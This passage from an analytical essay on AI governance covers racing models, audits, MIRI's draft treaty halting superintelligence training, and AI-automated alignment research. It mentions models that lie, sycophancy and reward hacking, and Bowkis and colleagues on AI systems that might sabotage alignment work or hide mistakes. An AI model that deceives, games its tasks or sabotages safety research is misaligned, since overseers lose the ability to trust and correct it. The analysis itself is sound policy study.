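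The 8.25% has three parts. The loss from waiting accounts for 0.25 points, each developer's neglect of the risk it imposes on the others adds 0.5, and competition for the prize adds the remaining 7.5. A racing developer therefore needs 33 times as much benefit from a month's delay as the three developers would need if they decided together.

The size of the contest is partly an assumption, though, because Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The calculation does show that the other two forces are far too weak to explain a race that fast.

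The effect of removing each force, or of adding a rule, is easier to see in the probability of catastrophe:

| Case in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One developer slows down alone | 0.06% (its rivals spend 35%) | 57% |
| Each counts all the risk from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
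| A head start no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule sets the speed, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule sets the speed, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The full common rule lowers the probability by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of the full reduction. If developers already counted all the risk from their own research, removing the contest would account for only 39% of the full reduction. The average of these two shares is 65%. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk, the average falls to 44%, and the risk to others that developers neglect matters more than the contest.

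The row with 25% spent on safety is the important one for the Accord. Audits might push companies towards spending that much, which would reduce the risk considerably. But when developers spend more on safety, another month of delay removes less risk, so they speed up and lose some of the benefit. The same happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their old speed, but they race faster and the risk ends up at 66%.

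A voluntary pledge to go slowly would not solve this, since each developer would gain by breaking it. The companies might also struggle to agree on a speed limit, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan notes that even the Accord's meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. This is one reason to want the government to set the rule.

The full common rule cuts capability research to almost nothing and lengthens the takeoff to 69 months. Developers in Gan's model can improve safety by using compute and time, yet the best policy for them as a group is close to a pause. Treating alignment as a cost therefore doesn't always favour letting development continue while developers put compute and time into safety.

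### When competitors slow down without being forced

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one constant speed, so it can't respond if a rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms watch each other and adjust continuously, which makes voluntary restraint more likely to succeed. The firms can race at a speed of 1, while the safe level of capability rises at a slower rate, g. Pacing means keeping capability at that safe level as it rises.

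A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances, and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. What happens depends on the "effective hazard", a single rate that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

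If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When both firms race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so both prefer to pace when the hazard is above 0.5. But a firm that paces while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a race can continue until the hazard is above 1.

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither wants to slow down unless it expects the other to follow. A public agreement on speed might help even without fines, because it would give each firm a reason to expect restraint from the other. The threat of a renewed race can then deter both from breaking the agreement. The Accord can't do this as it stands, because it sets no speed limit.

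Below the lower boundary, the firms are better off racing. They count only their own lost profits, so their choice may be terrible for everyone else. An agreement that relied on their self-interest would fail, and only an enforced rule could slow them down.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal models stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. When the risk is moderate, pacing continues only if that delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm build a large lead before its rival can react. Disclosing internal capabilities is therefore useful even if it proves nothing about alignment. The Illinois reports on internal use might partly serve this purpose, although the summaries go to the state and not to rival developers.

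### What an audit can certify when no method exists

Even if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, auditors could confirm that a company hired researchers, ran its tests, followed its framework and reported its incidents. Such an audit would certify the company's effort but not the safety of its system, because nobody has a test that could tell an aligned superintelligence from one that was only behaving well for the time being.

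Passing audits could then make people too confident. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) that the Accord should make people more confident that the companies' technology will "work as intended". That confidence may be reasonable for controls that stop today's models from breaking into computer systems, but it would be a mistake to extend it to a superintelligence.

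The models that support slowing down also depend on progress in safety. Without such progress, even a common rule would not slow the developers in Gan's model. This is partly because Gan assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, for instance because a highly capable AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. People who think we have no way to keep such an AI under control would reject that assumption, and could still favour stopping before the takeoff is complete.

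In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two boundaries in the example rise from 0.5 and 1 towards 1 and 2 as g approaches zero. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms could sustain pacing at g = 0.5 but not below g = 0.1. Voluntary restraint thus becomes harder to maintain when safety research is making the least progress, because the firms must then give up nearly all growth to stay level with the threshold.

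A good reply in favour of audits and disclosure is that they can help show whether a working alignment method exists. Suppose people give a proposed method a 50% chance of working, and an audit finds serious failures 80% of the time if the method doesn't work and 20% of the time if it does. The method's chance of working should then fall to 20% after a failed audit and rise to 80% after a clean one. If several companies tried their best methods and all of them failed, governments would have much stronger grounds for thinking that the problem is more than a matter of cost. If the methods kept working, the audits could show how much they cost to apply.

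This argument works only if the audit tests the method. If the auditor instead checks whether a company followed its own procedures, and 90% of companies pass whether or not their methods work, a pass leaves the chance at 50%. The audits in Illinois and under the Accord mostly check procedures, although a company could build demanding tests into its framework or its controls. Incident reports may be more informative, since an unexpected failure is evidence about the model even when the company followed every procedure.

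It also matters who sees the evidence. Illinois requires companies to give audit reports to the state and publish redacted versions, so officials and outside researchers could compare results across companies. Under the Accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's board. The committee could learn that the company's method had failed and not tell anyone else.

Even a well-designed audit gives only limited evidence about a superintelligence, because it examines current models, and an alignment method that works on them may fail on more capable ones. Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones, since a method that fails on today's models is unlikely to be enough for a superintelligence. But neither the Accord nor the Illinois duties described here would require developers to stop if every audit found that their methods didn't work.

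## The draft treaty to halt superintelligence until a safe method exists

If nobody has a working alignment method, a government that wants safety needs a rule that makes developers stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The agreement's fifteen articles would halt the advance of AI capabilities, possibly for decades.

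The central premise behind the draft treaty is that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, and that "regulators or an international standards body" know no more about it than the companies do. A licensing authority has to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Without a known method, it could only guess or refuse every application, like the certifier in Tan's collateral scheme.

Mandatory safety spending has a similar problem. A law could make every developer put 25% of its compute into safety, as in one of Gan's cases, but researchers might not know what to do with it. Such a law could still help, because they might use the compute to discover a method. But a developer could obey the law fully and still build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

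Scher and colleagues don't try to defend the premise fully, but they point out that a model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numerical weights, which an automated process sets and nobody can adjust by hand to give the model a particular goal. Users can still trick current models into producing forbidden outputs, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. If developers can't solve these easier problems, they argue, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones in time. This is decent evidence that today's methods are unreliable, though some of the failures could also remain because companies know how to make a model more robust but don't want to make it less useful.

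### How the halt would work

The treaty's drafters would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The treaty therefore limits the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.

| Total computation in training | Rule in the draft |
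|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, and an international body may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exceptions |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned, apart from specific exceptions |

The limits are strict by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft allows. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had by then trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the draft, people could keep using these models but could not train new ones on that scale.

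The draft also controls chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips designed for AI) would have to be in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule quite easily, but breaking the ban would take much longer.

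Limits on computation would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI. The proposal cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about 4.2 years a training run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^24 today. After 20 years, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of about 3.5 billion, and even home computers might be dangerous.

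For this reason, the draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would be a sign of forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers and track where they work. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so this might be feasible.

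An Executive Council, initially made up of only the US and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips, coordinate inspections and update the thresholds. By the proposal's estimate, a US pause alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a US–China agreement without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. The two countries would therefore try to get all other countries to join by offering access to chips and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. Countries could use cyberattacks or military force as a last resort against a project to build superintelligence.

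The draft revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The revision leaves most of the verification to the US and China instead of a central authority. Scher and colleagues (2026) republished the main paper in conference proceedings in July 2026 with the same premise and thresholds.

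### Costs and rival plans

The proposal acknowledges substantial drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the US would give up its technological lead, and inspections might expose sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could misuse some of their new powers. None of these drawbacks is an alignment tax, because they come from going without more powerful AI, not from making it safe.

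Scher and colleagues think that cheaper plans would fail:

- Governments could wait until AI looks more dangerous, but they might not recognise the danger in time. Once a dangerous model exists, they would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.
- A pause of five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. The authors don't expect AI systems to shorten the wait by doing the alignment research themselves, since early ones may be neither capable nor trustworthy enough.
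- Better defences would help against some threats, but others, possibly including biological weapons, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against.

An earlier paper by two members of the team, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), rates four possible futures by their risks:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
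|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements. They also seem to apply to a halt that countries have already set up, since the difficulty of doing so is listed separately as a drawback. The ratings for a failed attempt could be much closer to those in one of the other rows.

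The AI Futures Project proposed a less drastic plan in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a verified slowdown by the US and China, while companies in several countries developed AI slowly and openly. The plan would pace development and would probably need much of the same monitoring as MIRI's draft. Its success depends on people solving the safety problems along the way. If they didn't, the plan would only delay the mistake of building superintelligence without an alignment method.

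### Three different arguments for the halt

Scher and colleagues give three arguments for the halt. Only one of them, that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, depends on the method definition. Without a known method, the alignment tax is undefined.

They also argue from uncertainty, saying that many experts put the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction at around 10%. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They call a 10% risk unacceptable because industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

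This argument would still apply if someone had a method that worked 90% of the time. In the earlier compute example, a developer that used 81 units of compute on safety had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Getting to 99% would take 9,801 units, for a system that needed only 100 units for its performance. Someone who thought of alignment as a cost could therefore agree that a 10% risk is unacceptable, but ask developers to spend far more on safety rather than halt. They would have reason to support a halt if the extra compute was too expensive, or if developers refused to pay for it.

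There is good reason to prepare for a long halt even if it is unclear how hard alignment is. World leaders could end a long halt early if researchers found a solution sooner than expected, but they might struggle to extend a short one while companies were preparing to resume.

The remaining argument is that a halt would reduce other risks, including war, mass unemployment, terrorism with AI-designed weapons and extreme concentrations of power. People could support a halt for these reasons even if they weren't worried about misalignment, but these problems also have more ordinary remedies. A government worried about unemployment, for example, could support people who lose their jobs, and it would need to explain why a worldwide ban on training large models was better.

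### Who would decide that a safe method exists?

People who support the same halt for different reasons may disagree about its exit condition, meaning what must be true before governments lift it. If the only concern were the lack of a safe method, finding one would be enough to end the halt. But someone worried about unemployment might want the halt to continue even if aligned superintelligence turned out to be easy to build.

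Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions but leave the details open. Alignment researchers might need a years-long record of success and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. The world might also need strong controls against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the technology. World leaders could add problems such as unemployment to the list.

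None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles. The agreement has unlimited duration. It specifies who can change the rules, but not what they would need to know before doing so. The technical body can raise the training thresholds, but either the US or China can veto the change. Both countries must agree to fundamental amendments. Other countries can make recommendations, but the Council doesn't have to follow them.

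So two governments would ultimately decide whether a method is safe, and either could keep the halt in place for reasons unrelated to safety. A country that expected to lose a renewed race would have an incentive to find fault with every proposed method, while one that expected to win might be too easily convinced.

Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, has a simpler exit condition. It calls for a prohibition that would end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. Its website shows 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the political strategist Steve Bannon also signed, so the demand appeals to people who disagree about much else.

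Public support is the easier of the two conditions to check. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. Pollsters could repeat the poll later, although someone would have to decide how much support counts as "strong". This condition is also separate from the technical problem, because the public might reject a superintelligence that scientists had good reason to think was safe.

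"Broad scientific consensus" is harder to apply because the statement doesn't specify who counts as a relevant scientist or how many must agree. Researchers at AI companies know the most about the newest systems, but many would profit from an end to the prohibition. Excluding them would remove that conflict of interest but also much of the expertise.

A fair vote would not be enough if the voters had poor evidence. During the halt, researchers could test alignment methods on existing models and on the smaller ones the agreement allows. Success in these tests would be encouraging, but it would not show that the methods work on a superintelligence.

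The argument about a 10% risk implies a very high standard of proof. If society should take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times smaller than 10%, a superintelligence with a 1% chance of causing extinction would still be far too dangerous. Suppose people would accept a 0.05% chance, which is 200 times smaller than 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.05%, testers would need about 6,000 independent trials without a failure, and they could not safely run even one with a superintelligence.

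Most of the confidence would therefore have to come from understanding why a method works. Researchers could demonstrate this understanding by predicting in detail how the method would behave in, for example, a model trained with ten times as much computation. Inspectors could then allow one such model and check the prediction. A wrong prediction would be a reason to stop and lower the threshold again. Several correct predictions in a row would be much better evidence than a poll of experts, although the last step to superintelligence would still be a risk.

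The draft treaty has no procedure for judging an alignment method, but it gives its technical body some powers that such a procedure could use. The body can permit training above the usual limit for particular purposes, and it can test models to decide whether the thresholds need to change. Governments would be wise to write the procedure before the halt begins, while they don't yet know which country it would favour.

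### Can two rivals enforce a halt on each other?

The most immediate objection is that governments won't sign. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist, and they propose reaching the agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations and limited information sharing. MIRI adds that many policies seem politically impossible until there is a crisis or a change in public opinion. This is a fair reason to have a draft ready, but it doesn't make the necessary change more likely.

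If governments signed the treaty, they would have to find the chips. Large data centres are easy to detect because they are visible from the air and use enormous amounts of electricity. The authors are much less sure that governments could find clusters of around 1,000 H100s, which could reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The treaty's articles give countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but in an appendix the authors expect the smallest clusters to take up to two years.

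The draft treaty would combine many methods of detection. Inspectors could compare sales records with declared chips, and whistleblowers would receive protection and asylum. The thresholds also leave a margin for error, because the ban starts below the level at which models were expected to become dangerous. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. That margin is reassuring only if the research restrictions work, because better algorithms would make the same chips more dangerous every year.

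Delay could also make the draft's thresholds inadequate. In August 2025, the authors judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by doing research. They warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, limits on training will no longer be enough. Governments considering the draft now would have to recheck the 2025 judgement before relying on its thresholds.

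The draft is even less clear about what would happen if the US or China cheated. It allows surprise inspections of suspicious sites, but the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus. The council has only two members, so the country under suspicion could block any inspection. It could also prevent a formal finding that it had broken the agreement, because the text doesn't bar a member from voting on its own case.

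The draft treaty would have each country rely on its own intelligence agencies. A country with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage or attack it without the Council's permission, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Under the draft, force should be a last resort, and countries should limit harm to civilians and must stop when the threat is gone. Even so, if the final sanction is an attack by one nuclear power on another, the treaty might fail to deter cheating or might start a war over faulty intelligence.

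A country could also leave openly, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and other equipment for building superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and developed weapons despite sanctions. It mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the US and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but the draft treaty doesn't include them. Without them, a superpower could refuse to give up its chips, and the other countries would have to decide how to respond.

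### Concentrated power and forgone benefits

The halt would also give governments a lot of power. They would monitor researchers, restrict what researchers could publish or teach, and decide who could own large numbers of chips. The US and China would control the rules for everyone, and countries outside the agreement would lose access to new AI chips.

Scher and colleagues reply that the current path carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They argue that if someone built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give the world time to set up better institutions first. They also suggest limiting the new powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral controls.

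Their comparison is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with their main premise. A small group can use a superintelligence to rule the world only if the group can get the system to do what they want. If nobody knows how to do that, building one would probably cause everyone to lose control, including its builders. The reply therefore works best for readers who think somebody might solve alignment. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of a bad lock-in under a halt as medium, the same as under light regulation.

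The other major drawback is losing the good that more powerful AI might do, above all in medicine. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using today's models and develop AI for particular applications. The technical body could also allow very large training runs for medical technology. This would preserve many of the benefits, though perhaps not those that require a more capable general-purpose system.

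How long a halt would be worth these losses depends heavily on which argument for it is right. As a rough illustration, suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and that building it now carries a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people. A halt that removed the risk would save 800 million lives on average. Each year of delay would lose about 27 million, because there is a 90% chance that the system would have been safe and prevented 30 million deaths that year. The halt would stop being worthwhile after about 30 years, or after about 15 if it only cut the risk to 5%.

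If the risk is 95% because nobody has a method that works, the same calculation justifies a halt of more than 5,000 years. The calculation counts only deaths and assumes a constant population. Including future generations would make a long halt easier to justify at either level of risk. A 10% risk may be enough to support a halt of a decade or two, but a halt with no fixed end is much easier to defend if people have no idea how to align a superintelligence.

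## Research first: counting the discovery of a safe method as part of the cost

A government without an alignment method can halt development, but it can also pay researchers to look for one. The search takes money, time and compute, which people know how to budget for. If these count as part of what it takes to build a safe system, the alignment tax might become finite instead of undefined.

Suppose, as before, that an unaligned system costs $2 billion. Finding a safe method costs $20 billion, and an equally capable aligned system built with that method costs $2.1 billion. If a project paid for the whole search and built only one system, the tax would be (0.1 + 20) / 2, or about 1,000%. If the cost of the search were split evenly across a hundred systems, the tax on each would be 15%.

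No company wants to spend $20 billion on a result that its rivals can copy, so governments could fund the search or make the industry share the cost. But the $20 billion is an assumption, and nobody can say what the search would cost or whether it would succeed.

### Leike's two scenarios

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike discusses AI systems that do alignment research. Such a system also has to be aligned, and it may need extra compute to perform as well as an unaligned one. But it doesn't have to compete for customers, so he thinks it could bear a much higher performance tax than a commercial model. The size of the tax it could bear depends on how much research there is to do, and he gives two scenarios.

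In one case, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. Suppose that, with no tax on the AI researchers, the compute for this work would cost 1% as much as developing the new system. A 1,000% tax adds another 10%, bringing alignment to 11% of the development cost. That is quite bearable, though the same tax would ruin a chatbot.

Leike adds that this works only if the performance tax doesn't rise much between generations, because otherwise the taxes compound. If the next generation of AI researchers again needed eleven times as much compute, the original 1% would become 121% of the development cost. One generation later it would be 1,331%.

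In the other scenario, a fixed amount of research finds a solution that works for every later system. Suppose humanity can raise up to Y dollars before it is too late, and the discovery costs X, including the tax on the AI researchers. Then Y must be greater than X. Leike argues that the tax makes little difference unless the cost before tax is already very close to Y. That doesn't seem to hold for the high taxes he has in mind. If Y is $200 billion and the tax makes research ten times as expensive, a search that would have cost $1 billion is still affordable at $10 billion. But a search that would have cost $30 billion, which isn't very close to Y, now costs $300 billion and is unaffordable.

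Leike concludes that a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. Time is a stricter limit. If alignment research can't keep up with capabilities, he writes, we would have to slow down or pause AI progress, which he calls a very difficult coordination problem. Putting research first therefore makes a pause necessary only if research falls behind, but somebody would still have to notice that and enforce the pause.

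### A tax that rises and then falls

Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) uses the same kind of curve to represent both of Leike's scenarios, although one needs alignment work forever and the other needs it only once. For each level of capability C, the curve gives the level of safety S needed to avert the risk. He measures S and C by the total investment needed to reach them, so the safety tax is S/C.

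S levels off if a problem can be solved once and for all, but keeps climbing if the problem needs continual spending. Most real problems combine the two. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of lossy signals, but using them always reduces efficiency slightly.

Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect a peak. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only the safety measures themselves, because nothing important is left to discover. In between, people have to pay for the research as well as the measures. He thinks four features of the curve determine how hard it is to keep safety spending high enough, roughly in order of importance: the height of the peak, how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts, and the level where the tax finally settles.

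The figures below are invented to show such a curve. C and S are running totals in billions of dollars.

| Stage | C | S | Tax, S/C | Extra safety spending for each extra $1 on capability | Policy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak systems | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | $0.01 | Companies can pay unaided |
| Useful but risky systems | 100 | 10 | 10% | $0.11 | A common rule, so that no company gains by skipping safety |
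| The peak | 200 | 200 | 100% | $1.90 | Public research money, with a pause while safety catches up |
| After the discovery | 1,000 | 220 | 22% | $0.03 | A common rule that makes everyone apply the method |
| Mature technology | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | $0.02 | Ordinary regulation |

A fixed spending requirement would fit this curve badly. If a law made developers spend 10% as much on safety as on capability, that would be just enough for the useful but risky systems. At the peak it would provide $20 billion of the $200 billion needed, and by the last row it would provide $1,000 billion, two and a half times the amount needed.

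Governments could cover the missing $190 billion by pausing before the peak. If they stopped capability spending at $100 billion and put $50 billion a year into safety, this would take just under four years. The total is about what the Apollo program cost, so a tax of 100% need not be prohibitive for states.

Spending the money earlier might avoid the pause. However, Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety work may be possible only once capabilities reach a certain level, and he expects the cost of making AI safe to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right about both, researchers might have to do the most expensive work on systems that are already dangerous.

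### When nobody knows whether a method exists

Each point on the curve is a claim that a certain amount of spending would make a system of a given capability safe enough. If nobody knows whether a safe method exists for systems above some capability, the curve has to stop there. Drawing it rising to infinity would imply that no method can be found, which nobody knows to be true.

Cotton-Barratt's separate curves for different levels of risk can represent some of this ignorance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method exists and is within researchers' reach. If it is, each $10 billion of research has a 10% chance of finding it. After n rounds of research, the chance of having a method is

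0.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)

Spending about $150 billion gives a 40% chance of finding a safe method, and spending about $370 billion gives a 49% chance, but no budget gives more than 50%. If developers were going to build a superintelligence after the research regardless, and doing so without a method would be disastrous, there would be a curve for a 60% risk and one for a 51% risk, but none for a 10% risk. Only people who could accept a risk above 50% would have a finite tax to pay.

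The bet looks much better if researchers can tell whether they have succeeded, because governments could then allow a superintelligence only if the search had worked. The $370 billion would buy a 49% chance of a safe superintelligence and a 51% chance of going without one. After $100 billion of unsuccessful research, the chance that a method is within reach would fall from 50% to 26%, which would strengthen the case for a long halt.

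The alignment tax is undefined when no one knows a safe method. If the tax includes the research needed to find one, a government can plan around the amount it commits to that research, though it can't know whether the research will succeed. This gamble is reasonable only if someone stops developers from building the system in the meantime and people can recognise a working method when they see one.

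### Buying the discovery with AI labour

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to solve alignment within a fixed budget. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which had four years and 20% of the compute the company had already secured to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The company acknowledged that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty starts from the same premise, but OpenAI responded with a research budget and a deadline instead of a halt.

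OpenAI had disbanded the team by 2025, well before the four years were up. Companies drop projects for many reasons, so this isn't strong evidence against the idea, and researchers at Anthropic have developed it further.

Leike helped run one of their tests, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as people might one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as it could. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

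This discovery seems to have cost very little, but the method didn't carry over well. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Anthropic also says the problem it chose was unusually well suited to automation because a single number measures success.

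In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tested it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then saw its score, shared the result with the others and tried again.

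The agents' score came from three to five public tests of the problem. For each test, with a perfect score of 1,

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, so closing 90% on one test and 40% on another gives 60%, and closing none of the gap on one test gives zero. This stops an agent from doing well by fixing only the easiest test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they didn't let agents copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

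In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. They also improved results on a test the agents never saw for all ten problems, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. At the reported $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding chips.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was rather unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each person had up to eight hours and no chance to test or revise an idea, whereas the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap. The average human idea closed 20%, but the best human idea came much closer to the agents' result.

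In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. This is closer to what Leike's first scenario requires, where each generation of AI helps align its successor. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had a method that scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The method needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit measured the same ten problems the method was meant to fix.

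These results are good evidence that AI labour can reduce a finite alignment tax, but much weaker evidence that it can make an undefined tax finite, because people already knew what success looked like on every problem and had published methods for pursuing it. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks. They warn that some dangerous failures may have no test yet, or may appear only over days of work, which would make each experiment take far longer. Alignment could then fall behind capabilities, in which case Leike thinks AI progress would have to slow or pause.

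### The same model without a score to chase

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research with no numerical measure of success. They gave the central questions of two unpublished conference papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well on the ten problems. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

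They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing environments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgement. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and each finished with more than half its credit for running the model unspent.

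An AI reviewer rejected the agents' drafts in every round and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the whole approach. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own preferred answers to the same questions, knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. Still, the contrast with the ten alignment problems is striking. Finding a first method for aligning superintelligence looks more like the open-ended task, since researchers would have to decide what counts as progress. If that's right, spending more on today's agents might pay for many experiments without bringing the discovery much closer.

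### Recognising a method that works

Suppose that AI systems get better at open-ended work and we use them to research alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways we could still end up without an aligned system. The AI systems might deliberately sabotage the work. They might fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know that they had failed. Or they might produce a convincing solution with a serious mistake that nobody notices.

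The UK AI Security Institute researchers focus on mistakes that go unnoticed, which can happen without bad intentions. Much of alignment research consists of judgements that people are bad at checking, such as whether good behaviour in tests is evidence of how a more capable system will behave. If developers train AI systems to do research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that people miss.

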